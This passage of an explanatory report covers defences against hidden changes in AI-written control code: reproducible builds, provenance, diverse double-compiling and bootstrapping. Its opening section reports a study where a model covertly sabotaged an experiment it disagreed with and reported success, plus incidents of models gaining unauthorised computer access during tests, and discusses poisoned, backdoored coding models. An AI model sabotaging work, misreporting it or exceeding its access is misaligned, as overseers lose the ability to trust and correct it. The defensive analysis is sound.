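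### Models with goals of their own

The most direct evidence that a model might sabotage code on its own initiative also comes from Lynch and colleagues. In their scenario, an AI agent at a laboratory objects to an experiment on ethical grounds and loses the argument. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 made one undisclosed change. The other ten models did nothing covert in 200 runs, though many of them interfered without permission and told the team.

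In the run that the researchers describe most fully, Gemini made the experiment ineffective and reported that the experiment had completed successfully. It admitted the change when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary had left anything out. This is encouraging because asking such questions takes very little effort, but a single transcript is weak evidence.

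The researchers were looking for failures and had adjusted the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results do not rank the models fairly. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, and it may behave better or worse in real work. The model's motive was a dispute about the treatment of AI systems, which is unlikely to arise in work on code for a pump.

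### What developers and outside reviewers conclude

Anthropic has published a series of assessments of the risk that its models' own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In early 2026, Anthropic reached nearly the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. By April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from the more capable Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, the company raised its broad estimate for high-stakes situations to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

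Some of that summer's incidents happened on real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during security tests, after an outside contractor's test environment had wrongly left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. These incidents show models exceeding their authority outside a simulation, though none amounts to planting a hidden change in someone's product.

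In its April assessment, Anthropic lists code backdoors that would help future misaligned models as one of six routes to harm. It judges separately whether Mythos Preview would attempt this and whether the attempt would succeed. Anthropic found no sign of dangerous, coherent goals in the model, but found that it would sometimes take improper actions to finish a difficult task, and that earlier versions had in rare cases concealed what they were doing. The model's system card, the developer's published account of its abilities and tests, reports no clear case in training of deception unrelated to completing the task. Anthropic says it can't definitively rule out that someone poisoned the training data. It expected backdoors from deliberate poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch", according to the Opus 4.6 report quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical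 Weapon Development, Deception*.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed with its overall rating. But it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without an incident are weak evidence that code contains no hidden changes, since the hidden change in Juniper's firewalls went unnoticed for years.

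The ratings concern catastrophes and exclude deliberate misuse by people, such as a dishonest engineer, so an operator cannot read "low" as the chance that a particular patch contains a hidden change. The ratings also go out of date quickly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the August report covered events only up to July 15, which he thought was a long gap at the current pace. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended outside scrutiny to Google, Meta and OpenAI as well, but it covered AI agents used inside those companies, not code that their customers install.

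### The case that ordinary insecure code is the larger problem

Some people who work on software security would consider much of the concern about hidden changes a distraction, because AI systems write a great deal of insecure code without being prompted to, and attackers can exploit an accidental flaw just as well as a planted one. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveys 142 studies of software that people create by describing it to an AI. It cites an audit of 200 such applications that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90 percent of them, as well as evidence that developers with AI assistants write less secure code while feeling more confident about it.

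An attacker has little reason to corrupt a model that already makes the desired mistake, and poisoning research shows that some models do. When Roesner and Kohno were choosing which flaws to plant, they had to drop some because the models already wrote them on clean tasks. With one model, 8 of 10 programs had the flaw before any poisoning.

It is hard to dispute that ordinary flaws are more common than hidden changes in AI-written code, since evidence of the latter comes from experiments. An operator with one spare week should probably use it to look for ordinary flaws, and some of that work, such as code analysis, would also catch a crude hidden change. But the audited applications are a poor guide to control logic, because many of their creators can't program, while engineers review PLC code before installing it. An accidental flaw in a waterworks also usually needs an attacker who can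 find and reach it, whereas a hidden change can be designed to act on its own when the tank is full. Progress on insecure code won't automatically solve the problem of hidden changes, because an adversarial author can work around known checks.

### What changes when the author is an AI

The most obvious difference between AI systems and human authors is how much code they produce. Anthropic's August risk report said that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into the company's own products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Siemens' agent can produce a complete controller project in minutes, but human review does not speed up to match. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy for coding agents. At the second-highest, a person approves only the finished result, so someone who would have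 questioned a strange step along the way may never see it.

AI systems are also good at producing code that looks right. Whoever used the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust with useful improvements to xz before planting the backdoor. A coding model does competent work from the first day, and the supplier gives it access because it bought the model to do that work. The model's code comes with a reassuring explanation even when the code is flawed. In one of CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 produced a payment program with severe flaws, along with a claim that it followed "PayPal's best practices". Reviewers may have a small advantage if newer models make fewer accidental mistakes, as CrowdStrike's comparison suggests, because a hidden change disguised as a mistake should then look more out of place.

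Finally, many suppliers may use the same model, so a poisoned one could spread harmful code as widely as XcodeGhost did. A utility that buys its main controller's logic from one company and its safety controller's from another may believe that it has two independent authors when both companies used the same AI. The harmful code would also be harder to clean up than Induc, which antivirus companies could search for because it copied the same code into every program. A model can write the same harmful behaviour differently each time, leaving no common pattern. If researchers find that a model is poisoned, they can warn all of its users at once, but the warning helps a waterworks only if it knows which model wrote its pump patch.

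## Reproducible builds and whether the binary matches the source

An engineer who reviews the pump patch reads its source, but the controller runs a binary. Reproducible builds are a way to check that the two match. If other people can build the same source with the same tools, environment and instructions, and get a binary identical to the supplier's bit for bit, then the supplier's binary is what that source produces. This does not show whether the source does what the staff wanted or whether its author put something extra into it.

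The check also has to start from the source code, not the request for it. An AI agent may write different code each time somebody requests the same patch, so nobody can verify the patch by requesting it again.

### Reproducible, verifiable and signed builds

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reproducible builds from verifiable files. A build is reproducible if someone who has the source, environment and instructions can produce an identical file. A published file is verifiable if an outsider who starts with only that file can recover enough of this information to produce an equivalent one. A supplier may have a repeatable build but publish only the finished file, so an outsider has to work out which source version, compiler and commands were used. An operator who receives a patch needs the file to be verifiable, or a supplier willing to provide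 the missing details.

A digital signature is much weaker evidence, because it shows only who released the file. Many suppliers now add provenance, a record of which build service made the file, from which source and by which process. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry framework, grades these records on the four levels of its *Build* track.

| Level | What it requires | What it is meant to prevent |
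|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the build went, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| L2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened service in which builds cannot affect one another or reach the signing key | Tampering during the build |

No SLSA level requires anyone to repeat the build, so the customer depends on the build service. On May 11, 2026, attackers exploited this dependence to publish 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Their code ran inside the project's real build service and obtained the credentials that the project used for signing (SLSA, 2026). The provenance records correctly named the service, the repository and the workflow, so a customer who checked them would have found nothing wrong.

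Some reports described the records as Level 3. SLSA says that the service met only Level 2, and that Level 3 would have blocked this attack because it forbids the sharing between builds that the attackers relied on. That is plausible, but under Level 3 the customer must still trust whoever runs the platform. The SolarWinds intruders had reached the build server itself, and a record signed by a server that an intruder controls gives little assurance. A rebuild on someone else's machines does not depend on the original server, and SLSA expects that a clean rebuild of the TanStack packages would have differed from the poisoned ones.

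### Rebuilding the pump patch

The supplier of the pump patch first has to pin down everything that goes into the build. It has to identify the source by its hash, because names and version numbers are not reliable enough. *Reproducible Builds in October 2025* (Lamb, 2025) reports that a Siemens engineer found Debian source packages with the same name and version but different checksums. The supplier also has to record the exact version of the compiler and of every library, along with the settings and commands. In one package that Solarin and colleagues examined, the original build used version 3.2.3 of a code-generating tool and the rebuild used 3.2.6, which was enough to produce different files.

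Next, the supplier removes differences that don't affect what the program does. Many tools write the current time into their output, so the same build gives a different hash a minute later. Others include the name of the build folder, or list files in whatever order the disk returns them. The supplier usually fixes these by setting a fixed date, using a standard folder and sorting the files. Some programs insert random bytes on purpose. In April 2026, Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that has led this work since 2015, described Rust programs that include a random secret at build time to protect against a type of overload attack. Most users download the same finished binary, so the secret is public anyway.

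Someone outside the supplier's control then repeats the build on a separate machine and compares the hashes. The rebuilder doesn't have the supplier's secret key, so they can't recreate the supplier's signature. They can instead compare the files without their signatures, or attach the supplier's signature to the rebuilt file and test whether it is valid.

If the hashes differ, someone has to find out why, even though the cause is usually harmless, such as a date that the supplier forgot to set to a fixed value. A tool called diffoscope unpacks both files and shows where they differ. In August 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that a package's loss of reproducibility had led developers to a problem with the rules that AppArmor, a Linux security tool, uses to restrict programs.

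If the hashes match, the engineer knows that the supplier's build server added nothing that the rebuilder's machine didn't also add. A change made during compilation, as in the SolarWinds attack, would have caused a mismatch. But if the AI agent wrote an extra rung that sometimes overfills the tank, both machines compile that rung and the hashes still match. The check isn't designed to detect a harmful change that is already in the source.

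### What a match depends on

Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, express the idea behind rebuilding as a rule:

source₁ = source₂ ⇒ build₁(source₁) = build₂(source₂)

If two builds from the same source produce different binaries, the build processes differed. If the binaries match, either both are clean or both contain the same corruption, so how much a match shows depends on the rebuilder's source, tools and independence.

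The xz backdoor shows that the result of a rebuild check can depend on which copy of the source the rebuilder uses. Part of the backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, and did nothing by itself. The release archive also contained an altered build script, absent from the repository, that put the hidden material into the program during the build. Linux distributions often build from release archives. A rebuilder who did the same would have produced the same backdoored program and reported a match, while one who started from the repository would have got a program without the working backdoor and reported a mismatch.

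Even that mismatch might have looked normal, because release archives routinely contain generated files that are not in the repository. VCAligner, a tool that Reproducible Builds covered in July 2026, can reduce this noise. It compares a release's contents with the project's whole history to find the version the release came from, and it separates added files from changed ones. Its developers estimated that, for 2,984 Python packages, this would leave auditors with fewer than 65,000 changes to examine, compared with more than 10 million if they relied on version labels. A person would still have to recognise the altered script as hostile. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) reports one participant's remark at an industry meeting in March 2025 that "build scripts is where everyone has blind spots." Whoever was behind the name Jia Tan also had the right to publish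 to the repository, and if they had put the script there too, the archive and the repository would have matched.

Rebuilders can also use the wrong source by accident. Google and Oracle both rebuild popular Java packages on their own secured systems. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich, 2026) examines 85 releases of 28 packages in which the rebuilders' source differed from the original developers'. The main cause was tools that write additional code during the build. This generated code is a particular concern because a reviewer who reads only the repository never sees it. In three packages, the rebuilders and developers had apparently used different versions, in one case perhaps because the developers had attached the release label late or moved it.

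The toolchain must also be free of tampering. Rebuilding with Apple's genuine Xcode would have exposed the apps that XcodeGhost altered, but two developers using the same altered copy of Xcode would have produced matching apps. Muto and Suzaki, whose paper the Reproducible Builds project summarised in June 2026, object that a rebuild can't show whether the original build used the intended tools. They propose recording which files a build reads, so that outsiders can check which tools it used. This could reveal that a supplier used an unapproved compiler, but not that the approved compiler had been tampered with.

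A matching rebuild is stronger evidence when an independent organisation produces it. If two servers have the same administrators, one intruder may have compromised both, and an AI agent with access to both could alter both. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025), in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing*, noted that very few independent verifiers existed. The situation has improved somewhat since then. IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, added an independent builder in June 2026, and *Lila* (2026) presents a system for many parties to report their rebuilds of the same package to a shared database. To fake matching hashes from several unconnected organisations, an attacker would have to corrupt all of them, or something they have in common.

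A mismatch also has to stop people from installing the file. As far as Méndez Veiga and Hänggi knew in 2025, no package manager or app store used rebuild results to do this. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* that F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android software, now refuses to publish an app marked as reproducible if its own rebuild gives a different result. A demonstration from June 2026, which Reproducible Builds also covered, goes further and sets up a Debian computer to reject any package unless a chosen number of rebuilders have confirmed it.

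Some practitioners doubt that reproducible builds are worth the effort. At the meeting that Lin and colleagues describe, several participants found it interesting that two builds could give the same output, but saw no value in it and preferred provenance. The TanStack attack a year later is a good argument against relying on provenance alone. Their doubts about the effort are easier to defend, since a build service can generate provenance almost automatically, while a reproducible build can take a lot of engineering.

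### How often rebuilds match

Rebuilding works best where one organisation controls the build. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, builds packages on its own servers and records the environment for each. In May 2026 its release team decided that "Debian must ship reproducible packages" (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Debian now blocks a new package from the next release if its rebuild doesn't match, and blocks an update if it makes a previously reproducible package fail. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that over 98 percent of builds for that release had been reproduced on each type of processor. In a follow-up, Gevers said that the team would consider exceptions, and that the policy relies not on Debian's stress test but on a separate test that uses the recorded environment to check whether anyone can reproduce the binaries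 users receive.

Nix, a package system that describes each build environment in detail, had a reproducibility rate of up to 93 percent in 2024, according to a study of its history that Reproducible Builds summarised.

The results are much worse when developers build packages however they like and upload the finished files. Solarin and colleagues tested 34,005 packages from four such collections, using only public information to find the source and reconstruct the build. They counted a package as verified if the rebuilt file was identical or differed only in packaging details, such as dates, or in a fixed list of files and fields that don't execute. The table shows their results for packages without provenance records, along with results from three other studies. In *AROMA+*, Keshani, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) sampled one release from each project in the main Java collection. Nanni and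 colleagues rebuilt 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible, and Dietrich and White rebuilt popular Python packages with two different tools.

| Study | Software | Rebuild completed | Match, among completed rebuilds | Standard for a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solarin and colleagues | Rust | 74.7% | 87.4% | Same code |
| Solarin and colleagues | Ruby | 70.9% | 79.4% | Same code |
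| Solarin and colleagues | Python | 49.1% | 64.6% | Same code |
| Solarin and colleagues | JavaScript | 50.9% | 52.9% | Same code |
| Nanni and colleagues | Older Android apps | 83% | 94% | Every bit |
| Dietrich and White | Python, first tool | 68.0% | 15.4% | Every bit |
| Dietrich and White | Python, second tool | 56.5% | 19.1% | Every bit |
| Keshani and colleagues | Java | 32% | 12% | Every bit |

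The biggest obstacle for Solarin and colleagues was finding the exact version of the source. Packages with provenance records, which should help with that, verified more often, but most of the advantage came from the habits of the projects that publish them. When the researchers rebuilt the same packages with and without using the records, the records raised the verification rate by at most 3.6 percentage points. The researchers also traced the causes of mismatches in 134 packages. About 61 percent of the causes were different tool versions, files that the original build service had generated, or changes that it had made to the source.

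These rates reflect record-keeping more than tampering, and a more persistent verifier could probably raise them. But the study left out packages with no public repository, which made up 15 to 42 percent of each collection.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as a match. Dietrich and White wrote a tool that ignores variations it classifies as harmless, and it accepted 60.2 and 78.9 percent of the rebuilds that had started from equivalent source. The tool is useful, but the operator has to trust that the variations it ignores are harmless. Similarly, Solarin and colleagues do not regard their own list as proof that every difference they ignored is irrelevant to security.

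A low match rate also protects an attacker. When 98 percent of packages match, a new mismatch stands out and somebody can investigate the rest, but when only 15 percent match, mismatches are normal and nobody has time to pursue them. An adversarial author who can choose where to hide a change therefore has good reason to pick a project whose builds have never matched.

Nanni and colleagues' figures are the most relevant to equipment that stays in service for decades. Every app version in their sample had once been reproducible, but 17 percent could no longer be built at all. Missing components caused 76 percent of these failures. A waterworks that wants to recheck its pump patch in ten years should therefore store the compiler and libraries along with the source. The Nix results suggest this works, since earlier researchers could rebuild more than 99 percent of old packages.

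### Embedded systems and closed firmware

The statistics come mostly from software for ordinary computers and phones. Firmware is probably harder to reproduce because it consists largely of machine code for a particular chip. Solarin and colleagues found that packages containing machine code passed verification far less often than others, and Dietrich and White excluded such packages from their study because they are hard to reproduce. Pöll and Roland, cited by Nanni and colleagues, considered perfect reproduction of Android firmware images too hard and proposed "accountable builds", in which the verifier permits differences that have a legitimate explanation.

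Open-source firmware has nevertheless made progress. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) lists two firmware projects among those working on reproducibility: coreboot, which starts up computers, and OpenWrt, an operating system for routers and other embedded devices. By July 2026, OpenWrt had a public page with the results of independent rebuilds, including complete firmware images. The Civil Infrastructure Platform, which maintains a version of Linux for industrial equipment, has supported the Reproducible Builds project for years. The Yocto Project, whose tools many manufacturers use to assemble their own embedded Linux, tests its core packages for reproducibility. Those tests do not cover the code a manufacturer adds, which would include a controller's own functions.

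*Where did we fail?* (2026) replayed old builds from Zephyr, a small operating system for microcontrollers, and from other embedded projects. In 49 of 50 cases, including all 23 from Zephyr, the replayed build matched the original in whether the code compiled. This shows that people can reconstruct old build environments quite well, but it does not show that the binaries come out identical.

An operator whose controllers run closed firmware cannot check it by rebuilding it, because that requires the source, which manufacturers of industrial controllers generally keep secret. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of programs that run in protected areas of a processor, could cover only open-source applications for the same reason. SolarWinds' customers could not have rebuilt Orion either, but the company could have, as could an outside laboratory to which it had given the source.

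A manufacturer could reproduce its firmware internally on separate servers and have a laboratory confirm the result under a confidentiality agreement. The operator would then rely on the laboratory's word, which is still better than relying on a single build server. Even this may be difficult for older products. One participant in the meeting that Lin and colleagues describe was trying to document a build process that had been running for more than 30 years.

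Ron and Monperrus, whose work the Reproducible Builds project covered in February 2026, suggest a way for anyone to check that a binary matches its source without rebuilding it. They run the compiler inside a system that produces, along with the binary, a cryptographic proof that the stated compiler processed the stated source. Somebody still has to read the source and decide whether it is acceptable, and the proof would be equally valid if the compiler itself contained a hidden change.

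Control logic is easier to check because the operator usually has the source. A waterworks could compile the pump patch on a second engineering station that the supplier has never touched, then compare the result with the file it received. This would be a sensible precaution against a corrupted laptop, provided that the programming software gives repeatable output. But both stations would run the same manufacturer's compiler, whose source the waterworks can't read. If that compiler adds something to every program, the comparison won't reveal it because both files will contain the addition.

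## Diverse double-compiling and whether the compiler can be trusted

Rebuilding a program with the same compiler can't expose something that the compiler adds to every program, so somebody has to check the compiler itself. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) tests whether the compiler's binary matches its source. It can expose a corrupted compiler whose source is clean, but it needs a second compiler and good reason to believe that nobody has corrupted both in the same way.

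### A compiler that corrupts its successors

An engineer who distrusts a compiler's binary can't rule out tampering by checking the source and recompiling it, because recompiling requires an existing compiler, usually an earlier version of the same one. Paul Karger and Roger Schell pointed out this danger in 1974, when they evaluated the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. The Multics PL/I compiler was written in PL/I and compiled itself, so a trap door in it could "maintain itself, even when the compiler is recompiled" (quoted in Wheeler, 2009, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the dissertation that established DDC).

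Ken Thompson built a compiler that inserted hidden code into programs and described it in his 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. When the altered binary compiled Unix's login program, it added a backdoor. When it compiled the C compiler, it added both alterations to the new binary. Thompson could then restore the compiler's source to its original form, and each new compiler built from that source would still carry both alterations.

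Thompson tried this attack on another group at Bell Labs. The group noticed something odd because a bug, which a more careful attacker would have avoided, made the compiler grow by one byte every time they recompiled it. They experimented until the hidden change stopped reproducing, though Thompson was not sure they ever realised what it was. Wheeler's dissertation had reported that nobody in the group noticed, but *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* corrects this.

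The usual tests do little to detect a corrupted compiler. Many developers compile a compiler with itself, repeat the process with the result, and check that the two outputs are identical. A corrupted compiler passes because it reproduces its corruption in both outputs. Reading the binary is impractical for a large compiler, and Thompson had also altered the tool his colleagues would have used to read it. With XcodeGhost, there was a genuine copy to compare with, but there may be none if the manufacturer's own compiler is corrupted.

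### Wheeler's test

The programmer Henry Spencer sketched the idea of DDC in a short post in 1998. Wheeler named it, demonstrated it in 2005 and proved it in the 2009 dissertation.

Let c(s, e) be the binary that results from compiling source s with compiler e. The compiler under test is a binary A, and its maker has supplied a source, s_A, that supposedly matches it. The maker also says which compiler produced A. This is the parent compiler, with source s_P, and it is often just an older version of A. The tester chooses a second compiler, T, and runs two compilations:

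stage1 = c(s_P, T)

stage2 = c(s_A, stage1)

The tester then checks whether stage2 and A are bit-for-bit identical. Many compilers are their own parents, so s_P and s_A are the same, and the tester checks whether c(s_A, c(s_A, T)) = A.

Two different compilers almost never produce the same binary from the same source, so stage1 will normally look nothing like A. People often raise this as an objection, but stage1 and A should still produce the same output when given the same input, because they should be two versions of the same program.

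As a toy example, suppose that A is its own parent and that the rules in s_A translate every addition into the byte 07. T is an unrelated compiler that translates every addition into the bytes 31 99.

| Binary | Additions in its own code | What it writes when it compiles an addition |
|---|---|---|
| stage1 = c(s_A, T) | 31 99 | 07 |
| stage2 = c(s_A, stage1) | 07 | 07 |
| A, if honest | 07 | 07 |

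T produced stage1, so the additions inside stage1 are in T's style. But stage1 follows the rules in s_A, so it writes 07 when it compiles s_A again, and the resulting stage2 is the same as A.

Now suppose A is corrupt. It adds the byte 66 to any compiler it compiles, and it contains a 66 because an earlier corrupt version produced it. Neither T nor s_A contains a rule that adds a 66, so stage2 does not contain a 66 and the comparison fails.

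The test requires an exact match because no general method can decide whether two different binaries always behave alike, while any computer can compare bits. Earlier proposals had users recompile their compiler with a second one and use the result. Users then have to trust the second compiler instead, and anyone who corrupts it later can corrupt everything built with it. DDC uses T only as a check, so T can be slow or lack most features, and one tester can run it for everyone who uses A.

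### What the proof assumes

Wheeler wrote the argument in formal logic, generated the proofs with an automated prover and checked them with a separate program. The main proof shows that if stage2 equals A, then A corresponds to s_A, provided the premises hold. "Corresponds" means that A always behaves as its source specifies when the machine running it works correctly. Another proof shows that stage2 will equal A if the maker built A honestly and in the way it claims. A mismatch therefore means that at least one premise is false, but it does not show which one.

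One premise is that the parent compiler is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Most compilers are, apart from the dates they put in their files, because developers find unpredictable compilers hard to debug. Wheeler needs this premise only to guarantee that an untampered compiler will match. If the premise is false, the likely result is a false alarm, which wastes time but does not give false assurance. T need not be deterministic.

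T must also be able to compile s_P and interpret its language as s_P requires. This causes problems when a compiler's developers have used non-standard features that other compilers reject or handle differently.

Wheeler calls T trusted if there is justified confidence that it contains nothing that would affect the result of this particular test. T can have bugs or even a hidden change, such as one that adds spyware to web browsers, as long as the change does not act on s_P or s_A. The same requirement applies to the computers, the program that compares the files, and the way the tester obtains A. A corrupted computer could supply a clean compiler for testing while running a different one, much as Stuxnet showed engineers a clean version of a controller's program. Wheeler's remedy is to shut the computer down and read the file directly from its storage.

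De Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira object in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) that the corruption may survive if both compilers are compromised. Wheeler accepts this but argues that the defender has the advantage. A change in T would need to have exactly the same effect on these sources as the change in A, and the attacker would have to plant it without knowing which compiler the tester will choose. The tester can also repeat the test with several compilers, or write one and keep it secret. Wheeler's argument is persuasive if the attacker has broken into one company, but less so if the attacker can reach many compilers at once.

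DDC also does not show that the source is free of harmful code. If an AI agent writes a harmful rule into s_A and the maker compiles it normally, stage2 and A will match. In 2016, developers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding telemetry calls, with little documentation, to the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that DDC could not typically detect this. A match is still valuable because reviewers can then read the compiler's source instead of its binary, but they do have to read it, along with s_P.

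Reading only the latest version's source may not be enough either, because a harmful rule could appear in one version and be gone from the next while its effects persist in the binaries. Wheeler's safest option is to run the test on every release before anyone uses it to compile the next.

### Tools outside the compiler

Besides the compiler, a build uses programs that link, copy and tidy the finished files. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, showed that one of these can also carry a self-perpetuating change. They altered a utility that processes compiled programs, one of the small set of ready-made binaries from which the Linux distribution NixOS builds everything else. The change reappeared in later copies of the utility, even though their source code was clean.

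The researchers used a harmless change that made affected programs print a message. They built a complete NixOS installer and ran the 3,791 programs in it that can start from a command line. All of them printed the message except the Firefox browser, whose build does not use that utility. Every package still built, and none of the system's functional tests for the installer failed.

Malka and colleagues point out that DDC varies the compiler but not this utility, so the same alteration affects both sides of the comparison. A reproducible build that starts from the same ready-made binaries misses it too. This limitation comes from how people normally apply DDC, not from the method itself. Wheeler's dissertation had already suggested extending the definition of "compiler" to cover linkers, libraries and even the operating system, and running the test in a separate environment. An altered utility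 inside that wider boundary should cause a mismatch, unless the separate environment contains the same alteration. For this test, the tester needs the source of everything inside the boundary, and somebody has to review it.

### The demonstrations

Wheeler first applied DDC to the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), with the much larger GNU compiler GCC as T. The binaries did not match at first, for two reasons unrelated to tampering. A bug made tcc choose a longer form of some instructions when it compiled itself. Tcc also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so those bytes kept whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler patched both problems, the binaries were identical. The experiment showed that the procedure works, but it could not have caught a change that came from GCC, because GCC had also produced the first tcc in the chain.

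The second demonstration used two small Lisp compilers written by Goerigk, one of them deliberately corrupted. Both compiled an ordinary program to the same code, and both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. They differed only when they compiled a particular login program. The DDC result matched the uncorrupted binary but not the corrupted one, and the differences between the files immediately pointed to the login program. This is the only one of Wheeler's demonstrations with a hidden change to find, and the uncorrupted compiler's source is only about a page long.

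Wheeler used GCC to test diverse double-compiling at scale. He and a colleague first tried to re-create the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was built. Wheeler therefore compiled a fresh binary of GCC 3.0.4 and tested that, with Intel's C compiler as T. The first comparison failed, and it took a long investigation to find out why. GCC's build process had copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two compilers. With the build process corrected, the results were bit-for-bit identical. The test did not cover the assembler, the linker or the standard C library.

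Others have since used the method on GNU Mes, a small C compiler discussed below. They compiled it on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got the same binary every time. Wheeler believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use of DDC on a binary by anyone else. He welcomes it, but says it adds only limited confidence because three of the checks relied on GCC and the systems shared many components.

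The first result for both tcc and GCC was a false alarm. An operator or regulator who commissions such a test should therefore expect an initial mismatch and set aside time to investigate it. Assuming without checking that the cause is another harmless date or folder name would defeat the purpose of the test.

### How far diversity can be assumed

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers have long hoped that programs written this way would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with students at two American universities, who wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each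 program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted.

Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9 percent of the time. But they tended to fail on the same inputs, and some inputs made eight of them fail. The programmers had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 versions of the same program, 21 of which failed the acceptance test. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) compared the number of inputs on which two or more versions failed with the number expected if the failures were independent.

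| Authors and language | Versions written | Shared failures expected | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 23 | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 23 | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 23 | 6 | 424 |

The nearly equal totals for the agents suggest that the same difficulties in the problem led them to make mistakes in every language. All the versions came from one specification, which may account for some of this. The result is still a reason not to assume that programs are independent because they come from different vendors. More testing may not show whether they are independent. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

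Wheeler replies that Knight and Leveson's result does not undermine DDC. They tested whether programs make the same mistakes on any of a million inputs, while DDC compiles only the two sources, s_P and s_A. DDC is also used to detect a change that reproduces itself and selectively alters other programs, which takes clever programming and is very unlikely to appear in two compilers by accident. Wheeler concedes that both compilers could miscompile the sources in the same way, but thinks this is rare in mature compilers. His argument is convincing for honest mistakes.

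Diverse double-compiling does not rule out the possibility that one author deliberately put the same change into both compilers. Wheeler thought Intel's compiler was independent of GCC because the two came from separate organisations and Intel could not have copied much of GCC's code without a serious copyright problem. Both reasons would be much weaker if the same AI model maintained both compilers and prepared their releases. If somebody had poisoned that model, a single adversarial author would have worked on both compilers, even if the organisations had never shared code. The poisoned agents in Roesner and Kohno's study carried a planted habit into unrelated tasks, so a model could conceivably introduce the same flaw into two compilers.

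The experiments on shared failures measured accidental mistakes, so they can't show how likely a model is to deliberately make matching changes to both compilers. This would also be difficult, because the two changes would have to produce identical files and reviewers could see anything the model wrote into the source. But calling a compiler "trusted" requires justified confidence, and a tester who knows that one model maintains both compilers has less justification for that confidence.

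A tester could instead choose a T archived before AI systems wrote code, since a binary stored in 2015 cannot contain anything a model added in 2026. But old compilers often can't compile new source. Intel's compiler could not easily compile three newer versions of GCC that Wheeler tried, and building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013. The tester might have to build a series of intermediate versions to reach the one under test.

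### Bootstrapping from 357 bytes

Bootstrappable builds extend that idea by starting with a program small enough for a person to check by hand and building every later tool from source. GNU Guix, a version of Linux, is the best-known example. Like other versions, it traditionally started from ready-made compilers and tools, which the project puts at about 250 megabytes and describes as next to impossible to audit. In 2023, *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that the project had replaced this starting point with a 357-byte program.

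That program turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Its source is a list of those digits with comments, so someone who knows the processor can check every instruction. The stage0 project uses it to build a series of tools, each slightly more capable than the last, ending with a compiler for a simple form of C. That compiler builds GNU Mes, which consists of an interpreter of about 5,000 lines and a C compiler. Mes compiles a version of tcc, which is used to build an old version of GCC and then newer ones. More than 22,000 packages now depend on this chain.

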